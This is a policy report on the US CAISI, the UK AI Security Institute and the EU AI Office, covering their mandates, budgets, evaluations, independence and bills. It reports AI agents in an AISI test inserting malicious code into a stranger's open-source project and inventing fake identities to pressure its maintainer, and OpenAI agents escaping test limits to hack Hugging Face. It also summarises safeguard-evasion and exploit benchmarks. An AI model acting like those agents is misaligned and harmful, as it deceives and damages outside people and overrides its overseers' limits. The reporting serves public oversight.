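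EPTA's shared database also helps offices find one another's work, but some entries give little detail. The entry for POST's *Artificial intelligence (AI) and employment* (2025) has only a two-sentence description and a link. Language is another obstacle. For example, TAB published its full ChatGPT paper only in German. A small office could save more time if EPTA members translated their main AI findings and agreed on who would update them when new models appeared.

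## The US Commerce Department's AI testing center

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the US Commerce Department, tests AI models, which none of these parliamentary offices does. It has skilled staff and early access to some models, but no law specifically establishes it. According to press reports, Trump administration officials told it in June 2026 to stop publishing its reviews of models.

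### Origin and mandate

The Biden administration created the center in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, according to MeriTalk. It placed the institute in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and technical standards, most of them voluntary. NIST knew how to design tests with industry but had little experience telling companies what to do.

NIST signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to their major new models before and after release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or cover every frontier developer. CAISI also has agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In May 2026 the Commerce Department removed the details of those three agreements from its website without explanation, according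 to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the change as a shift of emphasis from safety to standards and innovation. In September 2026, President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). After the order, the center officially became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

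NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out CAISI's current mandate. CAISI is industry's main point of contact in the government for testing commercial systems. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, concentrating on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It also compares American systems with those of rival countries and looks for backdoors in the foreign ones.

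CAISI must also represent the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. This duty can conflict with its testing. If CAISI reported that a leading American model was dangerous, foreign regulators could use the finding to justify the rules that CAISI is supposed to oppose.

No statute establishes CAISI or lists its duties, so a commerce secretary could change those duties without a vote in Congress. Developers can refuse to hand over a model, and neither they nor other agencies have to act on what the center finds.

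### Money and staff

Published figures for CAISI's budget differ because some leave out a loan. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for fiscal year 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer reports a total of about $15 million for the year, because CAISI is also receiving a $10 million loan over two years from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government technology. The higher figure better reflects what CAISI can spend this year, but the loan covers only two years, so the lower figure is a better guide to its later funding.

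Comparisons with the UK AI Security Institute vary for the same reason. An Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), puts the British institute's budget at about eight times CAISI's, while Transformer puts it at almost six times. Both ratios imply a UK budget of $80 million to $90 million.

Even with the loan, CAISI has less to spend than OTA had in 1995, before adjusting for inflation. Its staff is less than a third the size of the British institute's. But Transformer reports that many people rank its experts among the strongest technical talent in Washington. They include Paul Christiano, the head of AI safety, who once led OpenAI's work on making models behave as their developers intend, known as alignment.

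### What a CAISI evaluation looks like

On June 16, 2026, the Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. A month later NIST released CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page report on the model's abilities and safeguards.

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own cloud servers. It first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to make sure that its setup was not reducing the model's performance. It then compared the model with others on nine sets of tasks. One set, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent security flaws in the software that runs web page code in the Chrome browser. The model receives a vulnerable version of the software and the patch that fixes the flaw, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. The score is the share of possible attack steps that the model achieves, from crashing the program to running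 any code the attacker chooses.

The table gives some of the results. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview are Anthropic models, and GPT-5.5 is OpenAI's.

| Test (scores in percent) | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on browser software (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive Diamond) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
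| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Advanced school mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

The tests of hacking and programming show a large gap between US and Chinese models, but a member of Congress who saw only the science and mathematics scores might conclude that China had caught up. CAISI combined all the results using item response theory, a statistical method also used for school exams, which estimates ability from which tasks a model solves and how hard they are. On CAISI's scale, a model with 400 more points has ten times the odds of solving a task, which would raise a 50 percent chance of success to about 91 percent. By this measure, GLM-5.2 roughly matched GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. In hacking, it matched Opus 4.6, which was four months old.

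Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, had placed the model's coding ability roughly between those of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. But in its assessment, CAISI found the model significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a programming test that CAISI had written and that had not leaked into the models' training data.

The results on safeguards were mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks but none of ten attack-building tasks from ExploitBench, which do not state a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. CAISI warned that anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, so the tests show only how easy the model is to misuse through prompts.

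Many well-equipped laboratories could have tested GLM-5.2, but fewer could have compared it with the three American models as CAISI did. CAISI tested those models' hacking skills with some of their safeguards switched off, and the public cannot use those versions. The assessment does not estimate how likely a real attack is or recommend a policy. A committee would still need somebody to explain how much danger a score of 21 percent on ExploitBench represents.

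### Two directors and an executive order

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became CAISI's director. The White House removed him four days later, and Chris Fall replaced him. Transformer reports that observers attribute his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose", and the administration had then designated it a supply chain risk, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

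Trump signed Executive Order 14409, reproduced in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on June 2. It gave agencies 60 days to set up a voluntary review of the most capable models. They first had to develop a classified test of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks and decide how well a model had to perform to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer could then ask whether its new model qualified. If it did, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Under the order, the section that creates this review can't be interpreted as authorizing compulsory licensing.

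The order does not mention CAISI. It puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency in charge of the review, and they must consult the commerce secretary through NIST's director. But the NSA's director decides which models are covered, and the order does not list the commerce secretary among the officials to consult on that decision. Gizmodo, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. The classified test covers only cyberattacks, whereas CAISI's mandate includes biological and chemical weapons.

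The Congressional Research Service warned that the review could miss dangerous models if major developers declined to take part, the definition was too narrow or the time allowed was too short. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, with no outside check for errors. It proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors. These centers do not depend on AI developers for money, but they work under contract to the agencies whose judgment they would be checking. They would therefore protect better against industry capture than against political capture.

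### The halt to publishing

A week after Trump signed the order, *The Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order. The newspaper named Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of the officials who gave the instruction, and linked the pause to growing concern that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the instruction, saying that carrying out the president's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort". Gizmodo, relaying the story, added that CAISI was expected to keep testing models internally.

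The halt was not complete, since NIST (2026) released the GLM-5.2 assessment on July 17, more than five weeks after the newspaper's report. Officials may have exempted foreign models, whose weaknesses are less embarrassing to the administration and to American companies. In October the AI company Scale also published a test of chemistry risks developed through a partnership with CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Others can use the test, but publishing it does not give Congress the results for any particular American model.

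### A small part in the Anthropic decision

The Commerce Department imposed its export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 three days after the newspaper's report. CAISI seems to have had little influence on the outcome. Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle among people close to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, the former AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders. CAISI seems to have tested the model a few days before it went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on its capabilities. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

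This account relies partly on anonymous sources and describes CAISI's tests cautiously, but readers can check some of Transformer's evidence. OpenAI's published safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the UK AI Security Institute found, and none from CAISI. CAISI may still have found vulnerabilities that the companies left out or agreed to keep confidential.

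### From Fall's resignation to the White House

Fall resigned in July after about three months. Stanciuc reports that the departure was confirmed on July 20. CAISI has had no permanent director since, and the head of NIST is doing the job in addition to his own.

The administration finished the framework for voluntary review in August but had not published it by September. According to ABC News, members of Congress began asking in August why CAISI had stopped publishing. In September Trump asked leading AI companies to undertake "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. His administration has not explained how it will check whether they comply.

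In October the news site The Information reported that three senior CAISI officials, whom it did not name, would move to the White House and report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed the story, in which a White House official said that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring CAISI's leaders closer to the White House's decisions on AI. A senior Commerce official gave a less confrontational account, saying that six months earlier Lutnick himself had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage CAISI.

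In November two former government officials told the Associated Press that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISI. One of the two stories describes a planned transfer of three people and the other an informal arrangement, but they came from different news organizations citing different kinds of officials, so the White House probably now supervises at least some of CAISI's work directly.

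| Events of 2026 | On record | Reported without a named source |
|---|---|---|
| Burns's removal, April | He lost the post within days | Hostility to Anthropic as part of the motive |
| Halt to publishing, June | The White House commented without confirming or denying it | The instruction, who gave it and why |
| Restrictions on Anthropic's models, June | The Commerce Department imposed export controls | CAISI's tests beforehand and their small influence |
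| Move toward the White House, October and November | CAISI has no permanent director | The planned transfer and the informal reporting |

### Political control or a route to influence

Critics see these events as political control of a body that should be technical. Some told the Associated Press they feared officials could alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts". The critics' best evidence is Burns's removal and the halt to publishing, but nobody has publicly produced a CAISI finding that officials changed.

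Others expect CAISI to benefit from being closer to the president. It might gain prominence and perhaps more money, according to ABC News. The Anthropic decision gives this view some support, because the president was listening to other people in June even though CAISI had the expertise. If its senior staff worked for Kratsios and Cairncross, they would have a better chance of taking part in the next such decision. The money is less certain, since Congress has to appropriate it.

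Security is also a reasonable argument for publishing less. A detailed account of how a model broke into a system could help an attacker do the same, and criminals could use even a table of scores to choose a model. However, the GLM-5.2 assessment shows that CAISI can publish scores and conclusions without instructions for an attack. Officials could also delay a report until the developer had fixed the problem. Security is an even weaker reason for withholding the rules of the voluntary review or taking details of testing agreements off a website.

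The evidence that CAISI has become less transparent is stronger than the evidence that politics has distorted its findings. CAISI may also gain influence, as some hope, but that would not resolve the complaint about transparency, because CAISI could have more effect on the president's decisions while Congress learned less about its work.

### Bills to put CAISI into law

The House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), sponsored by Representative Jay Obernolte, would establish CAISI in statute and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The June 16 text would keep it inside NIST and leave testing voluntary. CAISI could run both classified and unclassified evaluations and hire up to 15 technical experts on special terms, with pay above normal government rates. The commerce secretary could study whether to move CAISI elsewhere in the department.

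CAISI was in a weak position in June. The bill would address this by giving the center's director a place in any interagency White House process on AI policy and letting the director send assessments straight to the National Security Council. Congress would get a yearly report on topics including new AI capabilities that might affect national security.

The bill would do much less to protect CAISI's freedom to publish. The director "may" publish evaluations but would not have to. The commerce secretary would appoint the director, and the bill sets no fixed term and no limits on dismissal, so a director who published against the White House's wishes could lose the job as quickly as Burns did. The yearly report would also come from the secretary. A stronger bill would require CAISI to send its evaluations to the committees and the White House at the same time, with a classified annex where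 necessary.

Another clause would bar federal, state and local governments from regulating a developer's related activities using information the developer gave CAISI. CAISI would also need the developer's consent to publish the information. This should encourage companies to share more under a voluntary system. But it would be a problem if Congress later made testing compulsory, because the government might already know of a danger and be unable to act on it. It is unclear from the text whether the ban would cover CAISI's own results from testing a model the developer supplied.

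The bill would authorize $20 million a year, twice the current appropriation, and the statute would expire after five years. Obernolte called the sum "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it. According to Transformer, House rules prevented the committee from exceeding a $20 million ceiling set by the appropriators. Babin, the committee's Republican chairman, said in *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup* that the center's funding should "perhaps be higher than the proposed amendments". An authorization only permits spending, so CAISI would still depend on the yearly appropriation.

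The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously on June 25, a week after its introduction. That vote is the latest action listed on the American Institute of Physics' bill tracker page, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026).

The draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), which Obernolte wrote with the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, would change CAISI more. It would also put the center into law, but outside NIST, and would give it $100 million a year. The center would license the private organizations that audit developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These auditors would judge whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for the expected benefits of its models to outweigh the remaining risk.

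CAISI would thus become close to a regulator, though with limited powers. Developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations, according to Transformer. A violation would cost a developer $1 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, which also quotes an industry complaint about an "aggressive auditing regime". That fine would be small for a company with $500 million in revenue.

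Obernolte and Trahan published the draft for comment in June and have since tried to pass it in pieces. Most Democrats objected to a section that would override state AI laws. Obernolte and Trahan introduced one piece, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23 (Restrepo, 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*). Under that act, an under secretary of commerce would license the auditors, so CAISI might advise on the rules without administering them.

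Some members of the House Science Committee have discussed moving CAISI to the Energy, Defense or State Department, two people familiar with the talks told Transformer. The Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with warning that a profitable product is unsafe. The Energy Department has national security expertise and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. A move could reduce this conflict, but CAISI would still answer to a member of the president's cabinet.

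## The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is much larger and better funded than CAISI. It has published awkward findings about leading American models, including one from a test that got out of control. But it has no more legal power than CAISI, and it has access to unreleased models only when developers, and sometimes the White House, allow it.

### Mandate, money and legal status

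Rishi Sunak's government created the institute in November 2023, around the time of an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. It grew out of a taskforce that the government had started earlier that year with £100 million. IAPP's *Global AI Governance Law and Policy* quotes its original mission, to minimize "surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI". Its job was to inform the government, and it had no power to license or punish companies.

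In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). The announcement, reproduced in ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025), said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks to national security and on crime. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* criticized the accompanying partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and warned that frontier models carry security risks of their own. The partnership also matters for AISI's independence, because a government that wants to use a model in its armed forces has a reason to prefer reassuring test results. AISI still works on other subjects, and in June 2026 it published a benchmark, in five languages, of whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when asked.

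According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the 2026 Budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI, for AI-powered cyber defenses and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. AISI, which spends roughly $80 million to $90 million a year, will therefore probably receive only part of it. AISI said in its 2025 job adverts that most offers to technical staff were between £65,000 and £145,000. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with bringing leading technical experts into government even though private companies pay more.

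AISI began as part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The government reorganized its departments in 2026, and official pages differ on where the institute now belongs. AISI's website still placed it in DSIT on November 30. By then, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had moved to both the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the government's work, and a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The institute's location matters to Parliament because most select committees are organized by department. At least two Commons committees have written to Narayan about AI safety since September.

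No act of Parliament establishes AISI. According to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, the Labour government elected in 2024 promised to put it on a statutory footing, but the aim was to strengthen its voluntary collaboration with developers. eWeek reported that a planned AI bill would also make it an "arm's length" body, which ministers would fund but not run from day to day.

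The government then backed away from the promise. In July 2025 an MP asked whether AISI would get statutory powers, and Feryal Clark (2025) replied in *AI Security Institute*, a written answer, that existing regulators were best placed to deal with most AI systems at the point of use. In October a member of the Lords asked about binding regulatory functions, and Baroness Lloyd (2025), in an answer with the same title, stressed the institute's scientific research. In November 2026 the UK still had no law on frontier AI safety.

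The government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would toughen the rules for essential services, data centers and IT providers. Ministers are considering changes to cover serious AI incidents, but their public descriptions of the bill mention no new powers for AISI. A separate bill from the MP Alex Sobel, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, would ban the development of superintelligent AI. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government will not support Sobel's bill and that it is unlikely to become law. A text with the same title by the campaign group ControlAI would also set up powers to monitor and control such systems.

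### What AISI tests and what it publishes

Narayan told Parliament that AISI had tested more than 30 models by April 2026, from companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. He said its findings led to "tangible changes to AI models before deployment", but he did not name a model that had changed or say how long AISI usually had to test a model. The developers' own safety documents are more specific and list some of the weaknesses AISI found.

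The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, said that AISI had found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it tested, although the strongest safeguards now took longer and more sophisticated attacks to break. The expert effort needed to get around the safeguards differed by a factor of 40 between two models released six months apart. If the weaker model took ten minutes, the stronger one would take nearly seven hours. This is real progress, but a determined attacker would not be deterred by seven hours of work.

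A test on July 28, 2026 shows how AISI works and how its work can go wrong. AISI staff set AI agents a cybersecurity challenge involving GitHub, a website where programmers share and review code. They ran the challenge 122 times across several models, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. Agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project that belonged to people outside the test. They also created fake online identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving the code. The models involved were Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol.

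The developers' filters against cyberattacks were switched off, and the agents had access to the internet. AISI said it tests models this way to measure the most they can do, and that the public cannot buy them in this form. It said its staff had deliberately left the internet connection open, so the agents had not escaped a closed test environment. It notified GitHub before publishing its account, and wrote that it had never seen risks from autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting.

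The result is useful to lawmakers because nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone. It does not show how often the public versions would behave this way. The incident also reflects badly on the test, since AISI exposed a stranger's project to agents whose behavior it could not predict. To its credit, AISI reported the incident within about a week.

AISI can test open-weight models without the developers' permission. It found that two recent Chinese ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. CAISI reached a similar result for GLM-5.2, and agreement between two governments' testers makes the finding more credible.

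AISI also studies how AI affects people. In a study published in *Science* in December 2025, its researchers and university colleagues ran three experiments in which almost 77,000 participants discussed political issues with 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement before and after the conversation. Training a model specifically to persuade made it as much as 51 percent more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27 percent more persuasive. Tailoring the arguments to the individual mattered less. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A legislator drafting election rules could use this result more directly than a score on a hacking test.

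### What happens after a bad result

If AISI found two weeks before a launch that a model would substantially help someone make a nerve agent, it could tell the developer and suggest a remedy. If the developer disagreed, the decision would pass to ministers, whose answers to written questions in 2026 show that they have few options.

| Answered in 2026 | Question | Narayan's answer |
|---|---|---|
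| January 14 | How can the government delay or ban a model that AISI thinks could seriously help users develop weapons of mass destruction? | Cited laws for particular sectors, procurement rules and AISI's work with developers; named no power to stop a release |
| January 14 | Has the government set thresholds for dangerous weapons-related capabilities? | Other departments are responsible for defining them; did not say whether any exist |
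| March 5 | How adequate is current risk modelling for frontier AI? | Described AISI's role; gave no assessment |
| April 28 | Should the law require independent safety assessments before companies develop AI with dangerous offensive capabilities? | Regulators should deal with most AI at the point of use; AISI already works with developers |

The procurement law that Narayan cited can keep a risky supplier out of public contracts. In the nerve agent case, ministers could stop a government department from buying the model, but the developer could still sell it to anyone else. Other laws protect against chemical and biological incidents, but he named none that would let a minister postpone the launch.

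The Home Office, the Foreign Office, the Cabinet Office and the Ministry of Defence are responsible for weapons thresholds. This makes sense because these departments know much more about weapons than AI researchers do and can see secret intelligence. But with four departments involved, a committee may struggle to find one minister who will answer for the threshold. Members also cannot tell whether a test result is alarming unless they know what level the government considers too dangerous.

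In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Oli Ritchie responds to the view that AISI already protects the public by arguing that it can advise a developer to reduce a risk but cannot compel it to act. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) reached a similar conclusion. It listed ten gaps in the UK's framework, including missing definitions of acceptable harm, no statutory access to models and no power to restrict or halt deployment.

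In October Narayan told developers that they should not release a system if they could not adequately control its risks. This was advice, because the minister had named no power to stop them. Developers may still follow it, because a company that ignored a public warning from AISI could lose customers and prompt the regulation it wants to avoid. This pressure works only if AISI or a minister is willing to make the warning public.

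### Independence from ministers

Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. She then gave up both posts for personal reasons and became vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the government's AI taskforce. The Cabinet Office announced the change in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) and said a new adviser to the prime minister would follow.

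Her two jobs could conflict. As adviser she supported work on economic growth as well as national security, and Narayan praised her for establishing "AI Growth Zones", areas that the government has chosen for new data centers. That work can mean trying to attract the companies whose models AISI tests. An outsider would have had trouble telling whether a cautious conclusion came from the evidence or from the prime minister's plans, though the overlap does not prove that any finding changed.

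The arrangement also had an advantage, because test results could reach the prime minister without passing through several layers of officials. CAISI lacked such a route in June 2026, when people closer to the president decided what to do about Anthropic's models. AISI still has close links to Downing Street, where one of its two directors, Henry de Zoete, previously advised Sunak on AI. Moving Leung to a part-time role reduces the conflict, but ministers will still be able to reorganize, fund or close AISI without asking Parliament to change the law.

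### Independence from developers

AISI depends on developers for models and for many of its recruits, including Leung, who came from OpenAI. It also has a research agreement with Google DeepMind, whose models it tests. People who move between a company and its tester bring knowledge that outsiders lack, but they may also bring the company's assumptions about which risks are serious. Since companies pay more, some of AISI's staff probably expect to work for a developer one day, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms with developers.

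Supporters of AISI reply that this closeness makes its work possible. AISI has no legal right to access models, so it needs companies to trust it with their secrets. According to Westminster Brief, a minister told the Commons in May 2026 that it was one of the only labs in the world to have engaged with all the frontier companies. A hostile tester might see only finished products, too late to fix problems before the public is exposed to them. The record partly supports this argument. AISI has seen more than 30 models, and developers have published some of the weaknesses it found, which suggests that it is not merely a friendly audience.

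In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until US agencies had tested them, and a British official confirmed the request (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, whose head had reportedly helped to halt CAISI's publications. A senior US official said the policy applied "because they're American companies". Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that the company had declined to submit a model.

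The Trump administration reversed its position after 17 days, as The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reported on October 12, citing the *Telegraph*. The same day the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) confirmed that AISI was evaluating the latest models. AISI had lost access because of the US government, even though it had good relations with the companies and nobody had publicly accused it of doing anything wrong.

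A British law on access would only partly help. As the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out, most of the leading developers are based in the United States or China, beyond the reach of UK law. Parliament could still require tests of any model sold in Britain, and Google DeepMind is based in London. But an American company given contradictory orders by the British and American governments would probably obey its own government and delay its British launch. A legal right would be more useful against a company that refused access for commercial reasons.

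Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI reduce its dependence on early access by helping British companies that check AI systems become trusted suppliers, and by expanding research on verifying developers' claims. Other countries' institutes, including the American one, already use Inspect, AISI's free testing software. These plans are sensible, but the government hopes that the AI assurance industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. If ministers asked AISI to promote that industry, it would have to protect a commercial interest while also judging safety.

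### A research funder's chair at Anthropic

Movement between government and industry became a political issue in September 2026, after Anthropic appointed Matt Clifford to what Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called a "global lobbying role". Clifford had been the prime minister's AI adviser before Leung. He chairs the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious, high-risk research, and intended to stay there.

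In a letter to Narayan on September 4, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), Onwurah called the arrangement "a clear conflict of interest" because much of ARIA's research is about AI or uses it. She asked what assessment the government had made before letting Clifford keep the post, and how it would prevent him from passing on commercially valuable information, even unintentionally. She also asked whether some conflicts are too serious for recusal, in which a person stays out of decisions that affect their employer.

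Recusal can work when a board considers a grant to Anthropic or a direct rival. It works less well when the board discusses whether to spend more on AI, or which kind of safety research to fund, because almost any choice could affect a large AI developer. Clifford's defenders could say that a chair does not pick individual projects. They could also say that a public body benefits from somebody who understands the industry, but ARIA could consult him without having him as its chair.

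The dispute matters to AISI because the institute could soon work with ARIA. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the two bodies to develop research on AI verification together, and the government has promised more support for the field. ARIA might then fund methods for checking Anthropic's claims while its own chair worked for the company. The dispute does not show that Anthropic influenced AISI, because ARIA does not test models.

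### What reaches Parliament

Members of Parliament learn about AISI's work from its public reports and blog posts, from ministers and occasionally from its staff. POST has quoted one of AISI's test results in a briefing. Ministers answer written questions within about two weeks, but their answers on frontier risk mostly describe AISI's role and include little about its findings.

In July several OpenAI agents got around the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts models and data. Onwurah asked in her letter what incidents developers had to report, how confident the government was in their testing before release, and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. She requested a reply by September 18 and said she intended to publish it.

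On September 23, Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, the chair of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". On October 12 the government said it would examine how to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses, but it left the details for later. The commitment partly addressed Onwurah's concern about reporting.

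Committees can also question AISI directly. On October 13 Byrne's committee heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. It put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, then questioned AISI alongside senior government officials. This order was useful because members could ask AISI about what the companies and their critics had just said. According to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), Byrne said officials admitted that the government had not decided how or when to act.

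The committee published *Guardrails for growth* five weeks later. The report called AISI's work invaluable but warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about safety. Seven of the committee's 11 members belong to the governing party, so the criticism did not come only from the opposition. The report also shows what a legislature can add to an executive agency's work, since civil servants at AISI could hardly have published a list of failings in their own ministers' policy.

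On November 30 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, read parts of a letter from AISI's directors to the Liaison Committee, which consists of the select committee chairs. Byrne published the exchange in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). AISI was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. It also wrote that "current safety techniques have significant limitations" (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026) and that no reliable evidence showed they would be adequate for much more capable systems.

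Burnham then proposed four principles for an international agreement, including rapid reporting of incidents and checks by independent experts, who might work inside the companies. Byrne noted how closely the principles resembled his committee's report. Burnham also asked AISI to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting.

The letter is weak evidence of AISI's independence, although it was unusually frank for official advice and Parliament received it a day after the prime minister did. Burnham had already decided to put AI at the top of the agenda for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, and the warning strengthened his case. It also did not clearly go against the industry, because he said some people in the leading labs had told him that intervention was needed. A better test would be a finding that embarrassed the government, such as a serious fault in a model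 it had just bought. No statute requires AISI to send such a finding to Parliament, and this letter became public because the prime minister asked for it to be published.

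## The European Commission's AI Office and its scientific panel

The European Commission enforces the EU's AI Act through its AI Office. Unlike CAISI and AISI, which need a developer's consent to see an unreleased model, the Commission can demand documents and access from any developer the Act covers, and fine one that refuses. It has so far used only the mildest of these powers, and the articles that grant them do not require it to report its findings to the European Parliament.

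### Powers under the AI Act

Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the AI Act since August 2025. The heaviest apply to models with "systemic risk", which Article 51 presumes to include any model whose training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Article 55 requires their developers to assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. In *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the European Commission lists chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control among these risks.

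For the first year, the AI Office could only deal with developers informally, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to compel them to cooperate.

| Article | What the Commission can do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information from a developer | The request must give its legal basis and purpose |
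| 92 | Evaluate a model, itself or through outside experts, with access to source code if needed | The documents were insufficient, or the Commission is investigating a systemic risk |
| 93 | Require a developer to comply or reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | An order to reduce a risk must follow an evaluation that raised serious concern |
| 101 | Fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | An intentional or negligent breach, including a refusal to give information or access |

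A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore face a fine of up to €600 million. But the Act does not require a developer to submit a model for government testing before release. Models on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

### Who sits on the scientific panel

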